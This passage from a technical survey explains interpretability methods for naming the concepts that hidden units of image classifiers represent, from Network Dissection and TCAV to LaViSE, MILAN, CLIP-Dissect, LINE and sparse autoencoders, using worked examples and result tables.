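| Objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scenes | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Units with an accepted description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Approval of human descriptions | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
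| Approval of Network Dissection labels | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate the last three. Even in the last layer, where Network Dissection does best, its labels are clearly worse than descriptions written by people. Bau and colleagues found a similar progression in VGG-16, using the 0.04 cut-off. The units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The units two layers earlier matched fewer kinds of object (28) but more parts (25).

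The training task also affects how many object detectors a network has and how many objects they cover. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the researchers counted 81 object detectors covering 40 objects after training on scenes, and 49 detectors covering 21 objects after training on ImageNet. ResNet-152 had fewer object detectors after training on scenes (774) than after training on ImageNet (858), but they covered more objects (84 against 75). This fits Zhou and colleagues' earlier finding about beds and bedrooms, since a scene usually contains several objects that help to identify it.

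*Network Dissection* also examined networks trained without any labels, for example to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or to predict the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no units for colours, presumably because its input had none. The paper suggests that a network learns the concepts it needs for its task. If so, most of the concepts found in a classifier are not among its training labels but are closely connected with predicting them.

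All these counts depend on examining units one at a time. Randomly rotating the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer loses no information, but it cut the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. Training therefore seems to line up some concepts with single units, but Network Dissection can miss a concept that several units represent jointly.

### TCAV: an outside concept and a class score

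*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, which represents a concept as a direction across all the units of a layer. To test the concept "striped", a user runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in the chosen layer. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the striped examples.

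The next step brings in a class. For each zebra image x, the method computes how fast the zebra logit would rise if the layer's activations f(x) moved slightly along v:

S(x) = ∇h_zebra(f(x)) · v

Here h_zebra is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. If moving the activations towards "striped" raises the logit for 70 of 100 zebra images, the score is 0.7. A tiny rise counts as much towards the score as a large one.

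Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this test removed a misleading high score for "dotted" in the zebra class.

Kim and colleagues found that red mattered to the networks' predictions for fire engines, stripes for zebras and, more worryingly, the concept "female" for aprons. They needed only 30 pictures per concept to find that arms mattered for dumbbells. They state that none of the concepts they tested on these networks was a class label, but they tested "Siberian husky" for dog sleds, and that is one of ImageNet's classes.

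A more controlled test used four networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with captions of different reliability. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether it relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely followed these results. When 50 people used heatmaps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

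TCAV can also help explain errors. A network that graded diabetic eye disease often mistook level 1 for level 2. For level 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more severe disease. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight.

TCAV takes its concepts from outside the label list but scores them by their effect on a class. The linear classifier's accuracy on new pictures measures whether a concept can be decoded from the layer, independently of any class. But the score measures only how the concept affects one class's logit, so it does not detect a concept that is in the layer but affects no logit.

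TCAV also works on raw logits, so it has the same problem as Grad-CAM with the text unit in the small example network. In that network's last hidden layer, the gradient of a logit is that class's row of W, so S(x) is the same for every image and the score for each direction is either 0 or 1. The wheel direction raises only the car logit, so it scores 1 for car and 0 for dog and sheep, while the text direction scores 1 for every class.

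### Concepts that a flat boundary can't separate

TCAV needs a flat boundary between the activations of pictures with the concept and those of pictures without it. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) object that training doesn't guarantee one. Their example is a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last layer has to separate the four classes, but a flat boundary doesn't have to exist between the striped animals (tigers and zebras) and the other two.

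Suppose the last layer has two units. Tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). The classifier can easily tell the four apart, but no straight line separates tigers and zebras from lions and cows. The point (0, 0) is halfway between tigers and zebras and also halfway between lions and cows, so it would have to be on both sides of such a line, which is impossible.

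This arrangement is possible because the layer has so few dimensions. With three units, the four classes could sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and a plane could separate any two from the other two. Many real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, so the objection is weaker than it looks in the drawing. However, the linear classifier still has to find a boundary that works on new pictures.

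Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a region that can have several separate parts. They measure the closeness of two activation vectors with a kernel, a function that is higher for nearby points than for distant ones. If the kernel is e^(−d²), where d is the distance, a new tiger at (1, 1) has an average closeness of about 0.50 to the striped examples and 0.02 to the others. The positive difference counts as evidence for stripes. In practice, a support vector classifier uses the kernel to draw the region's boundary. The new score, TCAR, is the share of a class's images that fall inside the region.

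They tested this on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of 200 bird species. With 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept, the curved boundaries classified new examples more accurately than flat ones, especially in the later layers. They then compared the scores for each class and concept with the share of the class's examples that have the concept according to human annotations:

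| Data | Correlation with TCAR | Correlation with TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The comparison favours TCAR by design, because TCAR measures how often a concept is present in a class's images, and the annotations record the same thing. TCAV measures whether moving towards the concept would raise the class's logit, which can differ from how often the concept is present. TCAR doesn't use the logits, so it can show that a concept is decodable but not that the network uses it.

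Crabbé and van der Schaar also chose concepts that go with particular classes, such as a loop in a handwritten digit. A layer that recorded only which digit it was would pass this test, because the region for "loop" could surround the clusters for the digits with loops. In the example with four animals, the region for "striped" likewise means only "tiger or zebra". The results are therefore weak evidence that a layer contains anything beyond its classes. A linear classifier can also group classes this way if the layer is wide enough, so TCAV has the same weakness.

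Another of their experiments partly avoids this problem. They trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer, labelled only by whether the patient had died of it. They then tested whether the network's last hidden layer could distinguish the five grades that doctors use, and it did so with an accuracy of 90% to 100% for each grade. However, doctors compute the grade from two scores that were among the network's inputs, so an untrained layer might have distinguished the grades too.

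### Breaking a class score into listed concepts

A user of TCAV gets a separate score for each concept, and the scores don't add up to anything. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, instead divide the evidence for a class among a list of concepts. They first train a detector for each concept, which gives a direction qᵢ in the layer. They then write the class's row of weights as a sum of these directions plus a residual r:

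w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

Multiplying both sides by an image's activations a splits the logit into a contribution sᵢ(qᵢ·a) from each concept and a remainder r·a that no listed concept covers.

In the small example network, the sheep row is (2, 0, 1, 1) for fur, wheel, grass and text. If the list contains fur, wheel and grass, the decomposition is twice the fur direction plus the grass direction, with a residual of (0, 0, 0, 1). For a photograph of a sheep on grass next to a sign, with activations (1, 0, 1, 1), the sheep logit is 4. Fur contributes 2, grass contributes 1, and the residual contributes 1. An auditor would know that a quarter of the score came from something outside the list, but not that it was text or that text made no difference to the label.

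*ELUDE* (2022), a related method for explaining predictions, allows negative weights, unlike Interpretable Basis Decomposition. Suppose wheels counted against "dog", so that the dog row was (2, −1, 0, 1). With only positive weights, the wheel's effect would stay in the residual, but *ELUDE* can express it as −1 times the wheel direction, so named concepts account for more of the score. *ELUDE* also searches the rest of the layer for a small set of directions that affect the prediction but don't correlate with any listed concept.

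Zhou, Sun and colleagues report that their explanations were more faithful and interpretable than those from other methods, based on evaluations by online workers. Workers can judge whether an explanation makes sense to them, but they can't check what the network computed. Like TCAV, the method starts from a class, so it only describes the parts of a layer that affect that class's score.

### Features that are not on the list

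A feature that matches nothing on the list may stay unlabelled. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* gives the example of a unit that responds only to the leg of a wooden stool. The closest concept in Broden is "chair", but a stool leg covers so little of a chair that the unit's score might fall below the cut-off. The unit would then look uninterpretable, although a person could describe it immediately.

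A feature with no exact match on the list can also get the nearest name, which is harder to notice. People described one AlexNet unit as "horizontal lines", but Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk". They described another as "windows", and the method chose the texture "chequered". The GoogLeNet unit for white ellipsoids and jets was one of the network's two best matches for a listed concept. Suitable labels are scarcest in AlexNet's first layer. Raters approved of only 37% of the labels there, because Broden has too few colours and textures to describe most of the layer's units well.

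The same thing may have happened when the researchers took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and retrained it on scenes. One unit's label changed from white dogs to waterfalls. Among the 117 units whose labels changed, the old and new concepts had similar shapes in 47 units and similar textures in 31, but were similar kinds of object in only 13. Some of these units may have responded to much the same shape or texture before and after retraining, and been given whichever label fitted best each time, though retraining also changed the units themselves.

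A small residual in Interpretable Basis Decomposition doesn't rule this out. Suppose the list for the example network contains "carpet" but neither fur nor grass, and that the carpet detector has learned the direction (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) because a shaggy carpet looks a bit like fur and grass. The best fit to the sheep row is then 2.2 times the carpet direction. For the photograph of the sheep by the sign, carpet contributes 2.2 × (0.8 + 0.6) = 3.08 to the logit of 4, leaving a residual of only 0.92. The method would therefore give carpet as the main reason the network recognised the sheep.

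With TCAV, the name given to a vector depends on the user's choice of pictures. Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures of "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches showed pinstripes, so the vector may reflect suits and ties more than running a company.

A longer list helps, and LaViSE, a later method by Yang, Kim and Joo, can use words that nobody annotated in the reference images. But with any fixed list, people find only what they thought to include. An auditor who tested the horse classifier for grass, saddles and fences would not find the copyright watermark. The choice of reference images can also change the labels.

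## Describing features in words beyond the annotated concepts

Network Dissection can only name a unit after a concept that someone has already labeled in its reference images. Several later methods choose from a much larger open vocabulary. They get the extra words from models that have learned how words relate to one another or to images.

### LaViSE: from activations to word vectors

Yang and colleagues' method, LaViSE (Latent Visual Semantic Explainer), trains a small extra network, the explainer, to turn the target network's activations into a word vector. A word vector is a list of numbers, here 300, that represents a word, and words that occur in similar texts have similar vectors. LaViSE takes its vectors from GloVe, an existing collection that covers 400,000 words and was computed from text alone.

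To train the explainer, Yang and colleagues need a reference set in which people have labelled objects. Suppose a reference picture shows a football, and somebody has marked its outline. LaViSE runs the picture through the target network and takes the activations of the last convolutional layer. It keeps the values at the football's position in every filter and sets the rest to zero. The explainer turns these masked activations into a vector v̂. Training then adjusts the explainer, but not the target network, to bring v̂ closer to the vector for "football" than to the vectors for the other labelled concepts. For each wrong concept c, the loss is

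max(0, 1 − v_t·v̂ + v_c·v̂)

Here v_t is the vector for the right word. All the vectors have length one, so each product is a similarity between −1 and 1. If the right word is "football", and v̂ has a similarity of 0.8 to it and 0.3 to "bicycle", the loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5. The loss reaches zero only when the similarity to the right word is at least 1 higher than the similarity to the wrong one.

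LaViSE can describe a filter with words such as "stadium" or "referee" even if they are not labels in the reference set, because v̂ can still land near the vectors for those words. This is also a weakness, since the explainer has never been trained on a picture labelled "stadium". The word's vector is close to that of "football" because the two words occur in similar texts, so a filter that responds only to footballs might be named "stadium" as well.

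LaViSE has to name one filter at a time, and descriptions based on a single filter's map were very poor. It therefore gives the explainer all the maps, weighted by how well each one matches the map of the filter u that it is trying to name:

F_k^att = a(F_u, F_k) · F_k

F_k is the map of filter k, and a is the cosine similarity between two filters' maps, which is high when both filters are active in the same places. Suppose each map has only four positions, and a wheel filter has the map (0, 3, 4, 0), a car-door filter (0, 4, 3, 0) and a sky filter (5, 0, 0, 0). The similarity between wheel and door is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and between wheel and sky it is 0. When naming the wheel filter, the explainer receives the full wheel map, the door map multiplied by 0.96 and nothing from the sky map.

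To name the door filter, the explainer receives the whole door map and 96% of the wheel map. The input for naming the wheel filter is almost the same, so both filters might be named "car", although neither responds to whole cars. The name then describes a group of filters that are active together, and a reader can't tell how much of it applies to the filter being named. The explainer also processes inputs unlike those it was trained on, because it learned from activations masked by position and here receives whole maps with different weights.

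LaViSE repeats this for the images that activate the filter most, lists the nearest words for each, and keeps the most frequent words. Using between 5 and 25 images worked well.

### How well LaViSE's names fit

Yang and colleagues asked online workers to judge the names. For each filter, at least three people saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted. The table gives the precision of the top word and how often raters preferred one method's explanation when they saw both side by side. A ResNet has four blocks of convolutional layers, which Yang and colleagues call layers 1 to 4.

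| Target network and layer | Reference set | Precision, Network Dissection | Precision, LaViSE | Preferred Network Dissection | Preferred LaViSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (scenes), layer 4 | Broden | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26% | 42% |
| ResNet-18 (COCO), layer 4 | COCO | 0.42 | 0.70 | 12% | 49% |
| ResNet-50 (COCO), layer 4 | COCO | 0.38 | 0.68 | 12% | 48% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet), layer 4 | Visual Genome | 0.24 | 0.46 | 18% | 42% |
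| ResNet-50 (ImageNet), layer 3 | Visual Genome | 0.20 | 0.26 | 12% | 28% |

COCO is a set of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object labeled, and the version of Visual Genome used here has 1,208. On Broden, which was built for Network Dissection, LaViSE does only slightly better than that method. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LaViSE is nearly twice as precise as Network Dissection in layer 4, but more than half of its top words are still wrong. In layer 3, about three quarters are wrong, and most raters preferred neither method.

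Weighting by similar filters explains some of the gain. Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler version that uses every filter, but only where activation is strong. In layer 4 of the ImageNet network, this version had a precision of 0.37 for the top word, compared with 0.46 for the full method. Over the top five words, the precisions were closer, at 0.264 and 0.274.

To test whether LaViSE can find concepts that nobody labelled, Yang and colleagues trained the explainer on 70% of Visual Genome's categories and held out the other 30%, about 360. LaViSE recovered some of the held-out concepts, and it recovered more when the explainer was trained on more categories. However, the full list of possible concepts was known in this test, and choosing among 1,208 categories is much easier than choosing among 400,000 words. The held-out objects also still appeared in the reference images, with only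 their labels missing.

LaViSE did much worse in earlier layers. Yang and colleagues counted an annotated concept as correct for a filter and an image if its marked region overlapped the filter's active region with an IoU above 0.04, the cut-off that Network Dissection uses. Recall is the share of these concepts that appear among LaViSE's words:

| Layer of ResNet-50 | Recall, top 5 words | Recall, top 20 words |
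|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.226 | 0.373 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.181 |
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.092 |

In layer 1, the top five words therefore miss about 96% of the concepts that count as correct. The test itself may account for some of these misses. Early filters mostly respond to colours, edges and textures, but Visual Genome's categories are objects, so a filter for green edges could count as a "tree" filter on one image and a "bus" filter on the next. An explainer trained on object names has the same problem, since its training data contains few words for edges. Either way, these results give LaViSE's claim to explain intermediate layers partial support for the last block and almost none for layers 1 and 2.

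LaViSE can still be useful to an auditor. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on COCO photographs labeled only with the gender of the people in them, then looked for filters that were active more often for one gender. LaViSE's names for these filters included "food" and "white", neither of which is a COCO category. But it also gave the "white" filter the words "baseball" and "sleeve", and an auditor can't tell from the words alone whether the filter responds to white clothing, baseball uniforms or both.

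Yang and colleagues also compared two ResNet-18s with similar accuracy on COCO's categories. The one pretrained on ImageNet had filters for 219 concepts, and the one trained on COCO from random weights had filters for 150. Both had the same final training classes, so a list of those classes would not have revealed the difference.

### Captions for a unit's most active regions

A single word may not be enough to describe what a unit responds to. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a unit in a scene classifier that responds to grass near animals, but not to grass without them. The paper's method, MILAN, describes a unit with a short caption instead of a single word.

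MILAN starts with the 15 images that activate a unit most and hides everything except the active regions. The caption has to describe what these regions have in common, which ordinary captioning models don't learn to do. Hernandez and colleagues therefore collected their own training data. They took about 20,000 units from seven networks and asked three people to describe the common theme of each unit's regions. They used the resulting 60,000 descriptions, called MILANNOTATIONS, to train two models. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the regions E with the words d. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use those words for any unit at all. MILAN generates up to 50 likely captions and picks the one with the highest value of

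log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

Suppose "grass" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.02 in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.06 and 0.001. An ordinary captioning model would choose "grass". With natural logarithms, MILAN's score is −2.30 + 0.78 = −1.52 for "grass" and −2.81 + 1.38 = −1.43 for "grass near animals", so MILAN chooses the more specific caption.

Hernandez and colleagues compared the captions with people's descriptions using BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are. On four networks, each left out of training in turn, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, and Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25. Leaving out the p(d) term lowered MILAN's scores to between 0.27 and 0.34. Some of the gap between the two methods may arise because Network Dissection's one-word labels are unlikely to match a phrase closely. Hernandez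 and colleagues treat these scores as a sanity check and put more weight on what people can do with the captions.

In one experiment, researchers deleted a ResNet-18's units 2% at a time. Accuracy fell faster when they began with units whose captions had many adjectives or prepositions than when they chose units at random. This suggests that attributes and spatial relations, which no class name expresses, contribute a lot to the network's accuracy. But units described with adjectives are most common in the early layers, so the result may partly reflect how much the network depends on those layers.

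In a better test, Hernandez and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes. They wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training images and a random one in the corner of every test image. A ResNet-18 classified 58.8% of these test images correctly, compared with 69.9% of images without misleading text. MILAN's captions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units they examined. Deleting 13 of those units raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, whereas the same procedure without the captions raised it by less than 1 point. The researchers used the misleading test images to decide when to stop deleting units, but accuracy still rose by 3.1 points when they didn't. Although "text" was not one of the ten classes, captions mentioning it helped the researchers find units that affected the network's decisions.

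They also examined 12 networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. They searched the captions for words such as "face" and "nose", checked the units by hand on images with unblurred faces, and found 142 that responded to human faces, compared with 213 in ordinary ImageNet networks. A few seemed to respond mainly to female faces or to Asian faces. Clear faces were largely absent from the training images, so faces are a good example of an outside concept that a network can respond to with little exposure to it. The units may have learned something else that faces resemble.

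MILAN's captions can also be wrong or vague. One unit responded to yellow and green animals, food and instruments, but MILAN labeled it "noodle dishes". For a unit that people described as "sea life", MILAN generated "similar color patterns". It captioned a crowd "athletes", apparently because it described the surroundings instead of the highlighted regions.

*DeViL* (2023) presents another method that turns visual features into text. After training on MILANNOTATIONS, it had an average BERTScore of 0.382, higher than MILAN's 0.362 but practically equal to the 0.381 of ClipCap, an existing captioning model. DeViL did better than ClipCap on the other language measures.

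### Matching activations to an image-text model

MILAN needs people to describe thousands of units before it can caption a new one. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this by using CLIP, a pair of networks trained on pictures with accompanying text. One network turns pictures into vectors, the other turns text into vectors, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. CLIP can therefore score how well any word fits any picture.

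CLIP-Dissect takes a set of unlabelled pictures and a list of words. It scores every word for every picture with CLIP, records the average activation of the target unit on each picture, and looks for the word whose scores best match the unit's activations. Suppose these are the results for one unit, with CLIP's scores turned into probabilities:

| Picture | Unit's activation | "Zebra" | "Striped" |
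|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 9 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Striped shirt | 8 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Deckchair | 7 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Brown horse | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The simplest version of CLIP-Dissect multiplies each word's probabilities across the pictures that activate the unit most. For the top three pictures, "zebra" gets 0.60 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00006 and "striped" gets 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.036, so the unit is named "striped". Like MILAN, CLIP-Dissect penalises words that would fit most other units in the layer.

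The version that worked best in tests gives each picture a degree of membership m in the top group. The value of m falls from 0.998 for the picture with the highest activation to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. A picture with probability p contributes the factor 1 + m(p − 1). With m = 0.97 and p = 0.01, this factor is about 0.04 instead of 0.01, so a single picture that doesn't fit the word lowers the word's score less.

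CLIP-Dissect is also fast. It named all the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in under 4 minutes, compared with about 55 minutes for MILAN and over 4 hours for Network Dissection.

Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect's accuracy on the units of the final layer, where each unit's correct name is known because it is a training class. Given the list of 1,000 ImageNet classes, CLIP-Dissect named 95% of the final units of a ResNet-50 correctly. On a network trained on scenes, CLIP-Dissect named 58% of units correctly and Network Dissection 44%, with both methods choosing from Broden's concepts. These results show that the matching works, but they are weak evidence about hidden units, whose correct names may not be classes at all. Descriptions of hidden units can only be checked by human judgement. Oikarinen and Weng checked the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units and considered 65.5%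 a good match.

Even with pictures from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, CLIP-Dissect found the right breed for 46 of the 118 final-layer units that detect dog breeds, and the right species for 22 of the 59 that detect birds. For example, it identified the unit for "little blue heron" from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection couldn't do this, because a concept that isn't in the pictures has no region for a unit's activation to overlap with. But CLIP-Dissect must have had these exact names on its list, and they look like ImageNet's class names. Choosing the right name from a list of classes is easier than choosing it from a general vocabulary.

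Oikarinen and Weng found some support for using class names as labels. In the last hidden layer of the ResNet-50, units with a high weight for a class tended to have names similar to that class, and some appeared to detect almost exactly that class. However, the correlation between weight and name similarity was only 0.12 across all two million weights, and 0.26 for the 50,000 highest. Class names may therefore be good labels for some last-layer units, but a unit's weights are generally a poor guide to its name.

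CLIP-Dissect averages over each activation map, so it discards information about where in the picture a unit responds. It also depends on what CLIP can recognise, and Oikarinen and Weng warn that it may fail on specialised pictures, such as those from astronomy. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) addresses this for breast X-rays by replacing CLIP with a model trained on mammography and supplying a list of medical concepts. The two methods could therefore give the same unit different names, one everyday and one medical.

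### Methods from 2025 and 2026

In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) compare regions, as Network Dissection does, but without human annotators. The user lists any concepts, and a segmentation model that accepts arbitrary words marks them in the reference images. The method then searches for the logical combination of up to three concepts, such as "(cat and white) or dog", that best overlaps a unit's activity. It does this separately for five ranges of activation, so it can also describe a unit's weak activations.

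La Rosa and Gilpin used masks from a segmentation model in place of human annotations to explain 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. For the highest range of activations, the average IoU was 0.079, compared with 0.070 with human annotations. For the lowest range, it was 0.212, compared with 0.219. The explanations therefore fit about as well as those based on human annotations, though each method was scored against its own masks. If the segmentation model marks a region wrongly, a unit can have a good score for the wrong concept.

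Even this method needs a list of concepts from the user. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest concepts instead. It starts with the names of ten ImageNet classes, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. The language model receives these names and the unit's responses to them, then proposes a new concept. An image generator produces five pictures of the concept, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. The language model receives the updated scores before its next proposal. After ten rounds, the language model suggests one broader concept based on the best three, and LINE returns the name with the highest score. For one unit, the early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search ended with "weightlifting".

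Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three other methods on the benchmark from *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark uses generated pictures of the proposed concept and measures whether the unit responds more to them than to control pictures. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every picture of the concept activates the unit more than every control picture. INVERT matches units to combinations of labelled concepts, and Describe-and-Dissect has one model describe crops of the most activating images and another summarise the descriptions. The second column below averages the reported scores for only the four ResNets, because a software bug affected Describe-and-Dissect's results on the two vision transformers.

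| Method | AUC, all six networks | AUC, four ResNets |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.83 |

LINE has the best results here, but the benchmark favors it. LINE chooses names by how strongly generated pictures activate the unit, and the benchmark scores names in nearly the same way, with the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

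Another test, which used no generated pictures, measured the correlation between a unit's activation and an image-text model's score for how well the unit's name fits each picture. LINE had the highest average correlation, but only about 0.05, compared with 0.04 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.02 for the other two methods. Most concepts appear in few pictures, which may keep these correlations low even for good names. Still, a name that describes what activates a unit most strongly evidently predicts little about its activation on ordinary pictures.

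About 25% of the names LINE selected were new, and the rest came from the ImageNet classes it started with. Three of the six networks had been trained on ImageNet, so many of these were the names of training classes. This is some evidence that class names describe last-layer units better than one might expect. But the search started from class names and had only ten rounds to improve on them. When Zaigrajew and colleagues allowed 20 rounds, LINE kept finding better names after the tenth. It also failed to find "graduation attire" for one feature, which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute partly to unrelated starting names.

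Researchers checked LINE's names for some units by editing photographs. Removing the volcano from a picture reduced the activation of the "volcano" unit to almost zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another unit. The editing sometimes failed or left visible flaws, so a negative result would have been hard to interpret.

Other recent work gives the describing model more information. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes MAIA, in which a language model can look at the images that most activate a unit, generate new images and edit existing ones before it writes a description. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether models that take both images and text write better labels when they also receive contrasting examples. It includes a case study on skin lesions, which can look very similar even when their diagnoses differ.

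### Where the words come from

All these methods can name concepts that are missing from the training classes. They differ in what supplies the words, and in how well they handle the other kinds of outside concept:

| Method | What supplies the words | Data needed | Missing from the training images | Missing from the annotations | No established name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaViSE | 400,000 word vectors | Images with labelled objects | Yes | Yes, through related words | No |
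| MILAN | People's descriptions of other units | 60,000 descriptions, then unlabelled images | Yes, as with blurred faces | Yes | Sometimes, as a phrase |
| CLIP-Dissect | A list, scored by CLIP | Unlabelled images | Yes | Yes | No |
| La Rosa and Gilpin | A list, located by a segmentation model | Unlabelled images | Yes | Yes | Only if the user lists its parts |
| LINE | A language model | Labelled images for the starting names, and an image generator | Yes, if the generator can draw it | Yes | Sometimes, as a phrase |

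"Yes" means that the method can produce such a name, not that the name will be right.

Features without an established name remain the hardest to describe. None of the vocabularies has a single word for the GoogLeNet unit that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. MILAN could in principle write a phrase that covers both, but its caption for a similar unit, which responded to dog faces and cupcakes, left out the cupcakes. LINE may explore only one of a unit's meanings, because it bases each new proposal on earlier ones that scored well. La Rosa and Gilpin's method could express the GoogLeNet unit as "ellipsoid or jet", but only if the user had thought to put both on the list.

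## Finding features without a list of labels

CLIP-Dissect and similar methods can only report a feature that fits some word or phrase. Researchers can also look for recurring patterns in a layer's activations first and name them afterwards. Neither the class list nor a vocabulary then determines which patterns they find, although the choice of images and layer still affects the results.

### Grouping images by their activations

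Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, used non-negative matrix factorisation, as CRAFT does, but on whole images from all classes at once. They put the images' pixels into a matrix D and a layer's activations into a matrix A, with one column per image in each. They then looked for non-negative matrices such that

D ≈ PF and A ≈ OF

F holds the amount of each pattern in each image. Both equations share F, so each pattern has a set of pixels (a column of P) and a set of units (a column of O). If pictures of ships and dolphins contain a lot of the same pattern, its pixel column might show blue along the bottom, and its unit column would show which units respond to these pictures. P ties each pattern to fixed positions, so it suits a sky better than a wheel, which can appear anywhere in an image.

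Saini and Papalexakis applied this to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and named each pattern after the superclass that activated it most. The network had never received the superclass labels. But people made the superclasses by grouping the training classes, so a pattern for blue water could be named "aquatic mammals".

Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, group images by which units are on, meaning above zero, and ignore how strongly they are on. The distance between two images is the number of units whose states differ:

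| Photograph | Values of four units | On (1) or off (0) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 0.2, 5 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| B | 0.1, 0, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| C | 3, 0.5, 0, 5 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |

By ordinary distance, A is much closer to C (0.5) than to B (5.3). But A and B have the same units on, while A and C differ in two units. If two images have the same units on throughout the later layers, the network turns their activations into logits with the same linear formula, so Chang and colleagues expected such images to share a concept.

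One method starts with an image and finds its nearest neighbours. It then selects a small set of units, typically 9 to 15, whose states best separate this group from other images. A unit that is on in all the neighbours and in 10% of other images would be a good choice. Any image with the same states in the selected units joins the group. One group contained pictures from the classes "oboe", "stage" and "cocktail shaker", all showing a person with a stick. The method also suggested why a network had mistaken a French bulldog for a saluki, since the selected units responded to long legs.

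For a numerical test, Chang and colleagues trained three networks only to tell cats from dogs and checked whether the groups matched breeds. Between 35% and 41% of the images in a group showed the same breed as the starting image. The data set has 37 breeds, so groups that separated only cats from dogs would score about 5%. Grouping by ordinary distance gave 17% to 28%. The comparison did not include an untrained network, which might also beat 5% because animals of one breed look alike.

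In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) trace how concepts in one layer contribute to concepts in the next. They take 50 images of a class and divide each into segments by clustering the network's own activations, with finer segments in earlier layers. They then cluster the segments from all 50 images, and the centre of each cluster stands for a concept.

The method links two layers by adapting TCAV, replacing the class logit with the distance between the later layer's activations and q. The strength of a link is the share of segments for which moving the earlier activations towards the earlier concept brings the later activations closer to q. In a VGG-16, the concepts of wheels and asphalt in one layer both linked to "wheel on the road" in the next. Across three networks, the number of concepts per class peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through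 the layers, then fell to about two in the last layer, typically the object and its background.

The method doesn't need a list of concepts, but the 50 images and the logit for the final link still come from the class. A pattern that appears once in each of many classes would be hard to find this way.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network used to look for thousands of features at once, without sorting images by class. It addresses the problem that single units often respond to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction. The directions overlap, but this causes little confusion if only a few features are present in each patch.

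Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations. For the activations x of one image patch, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

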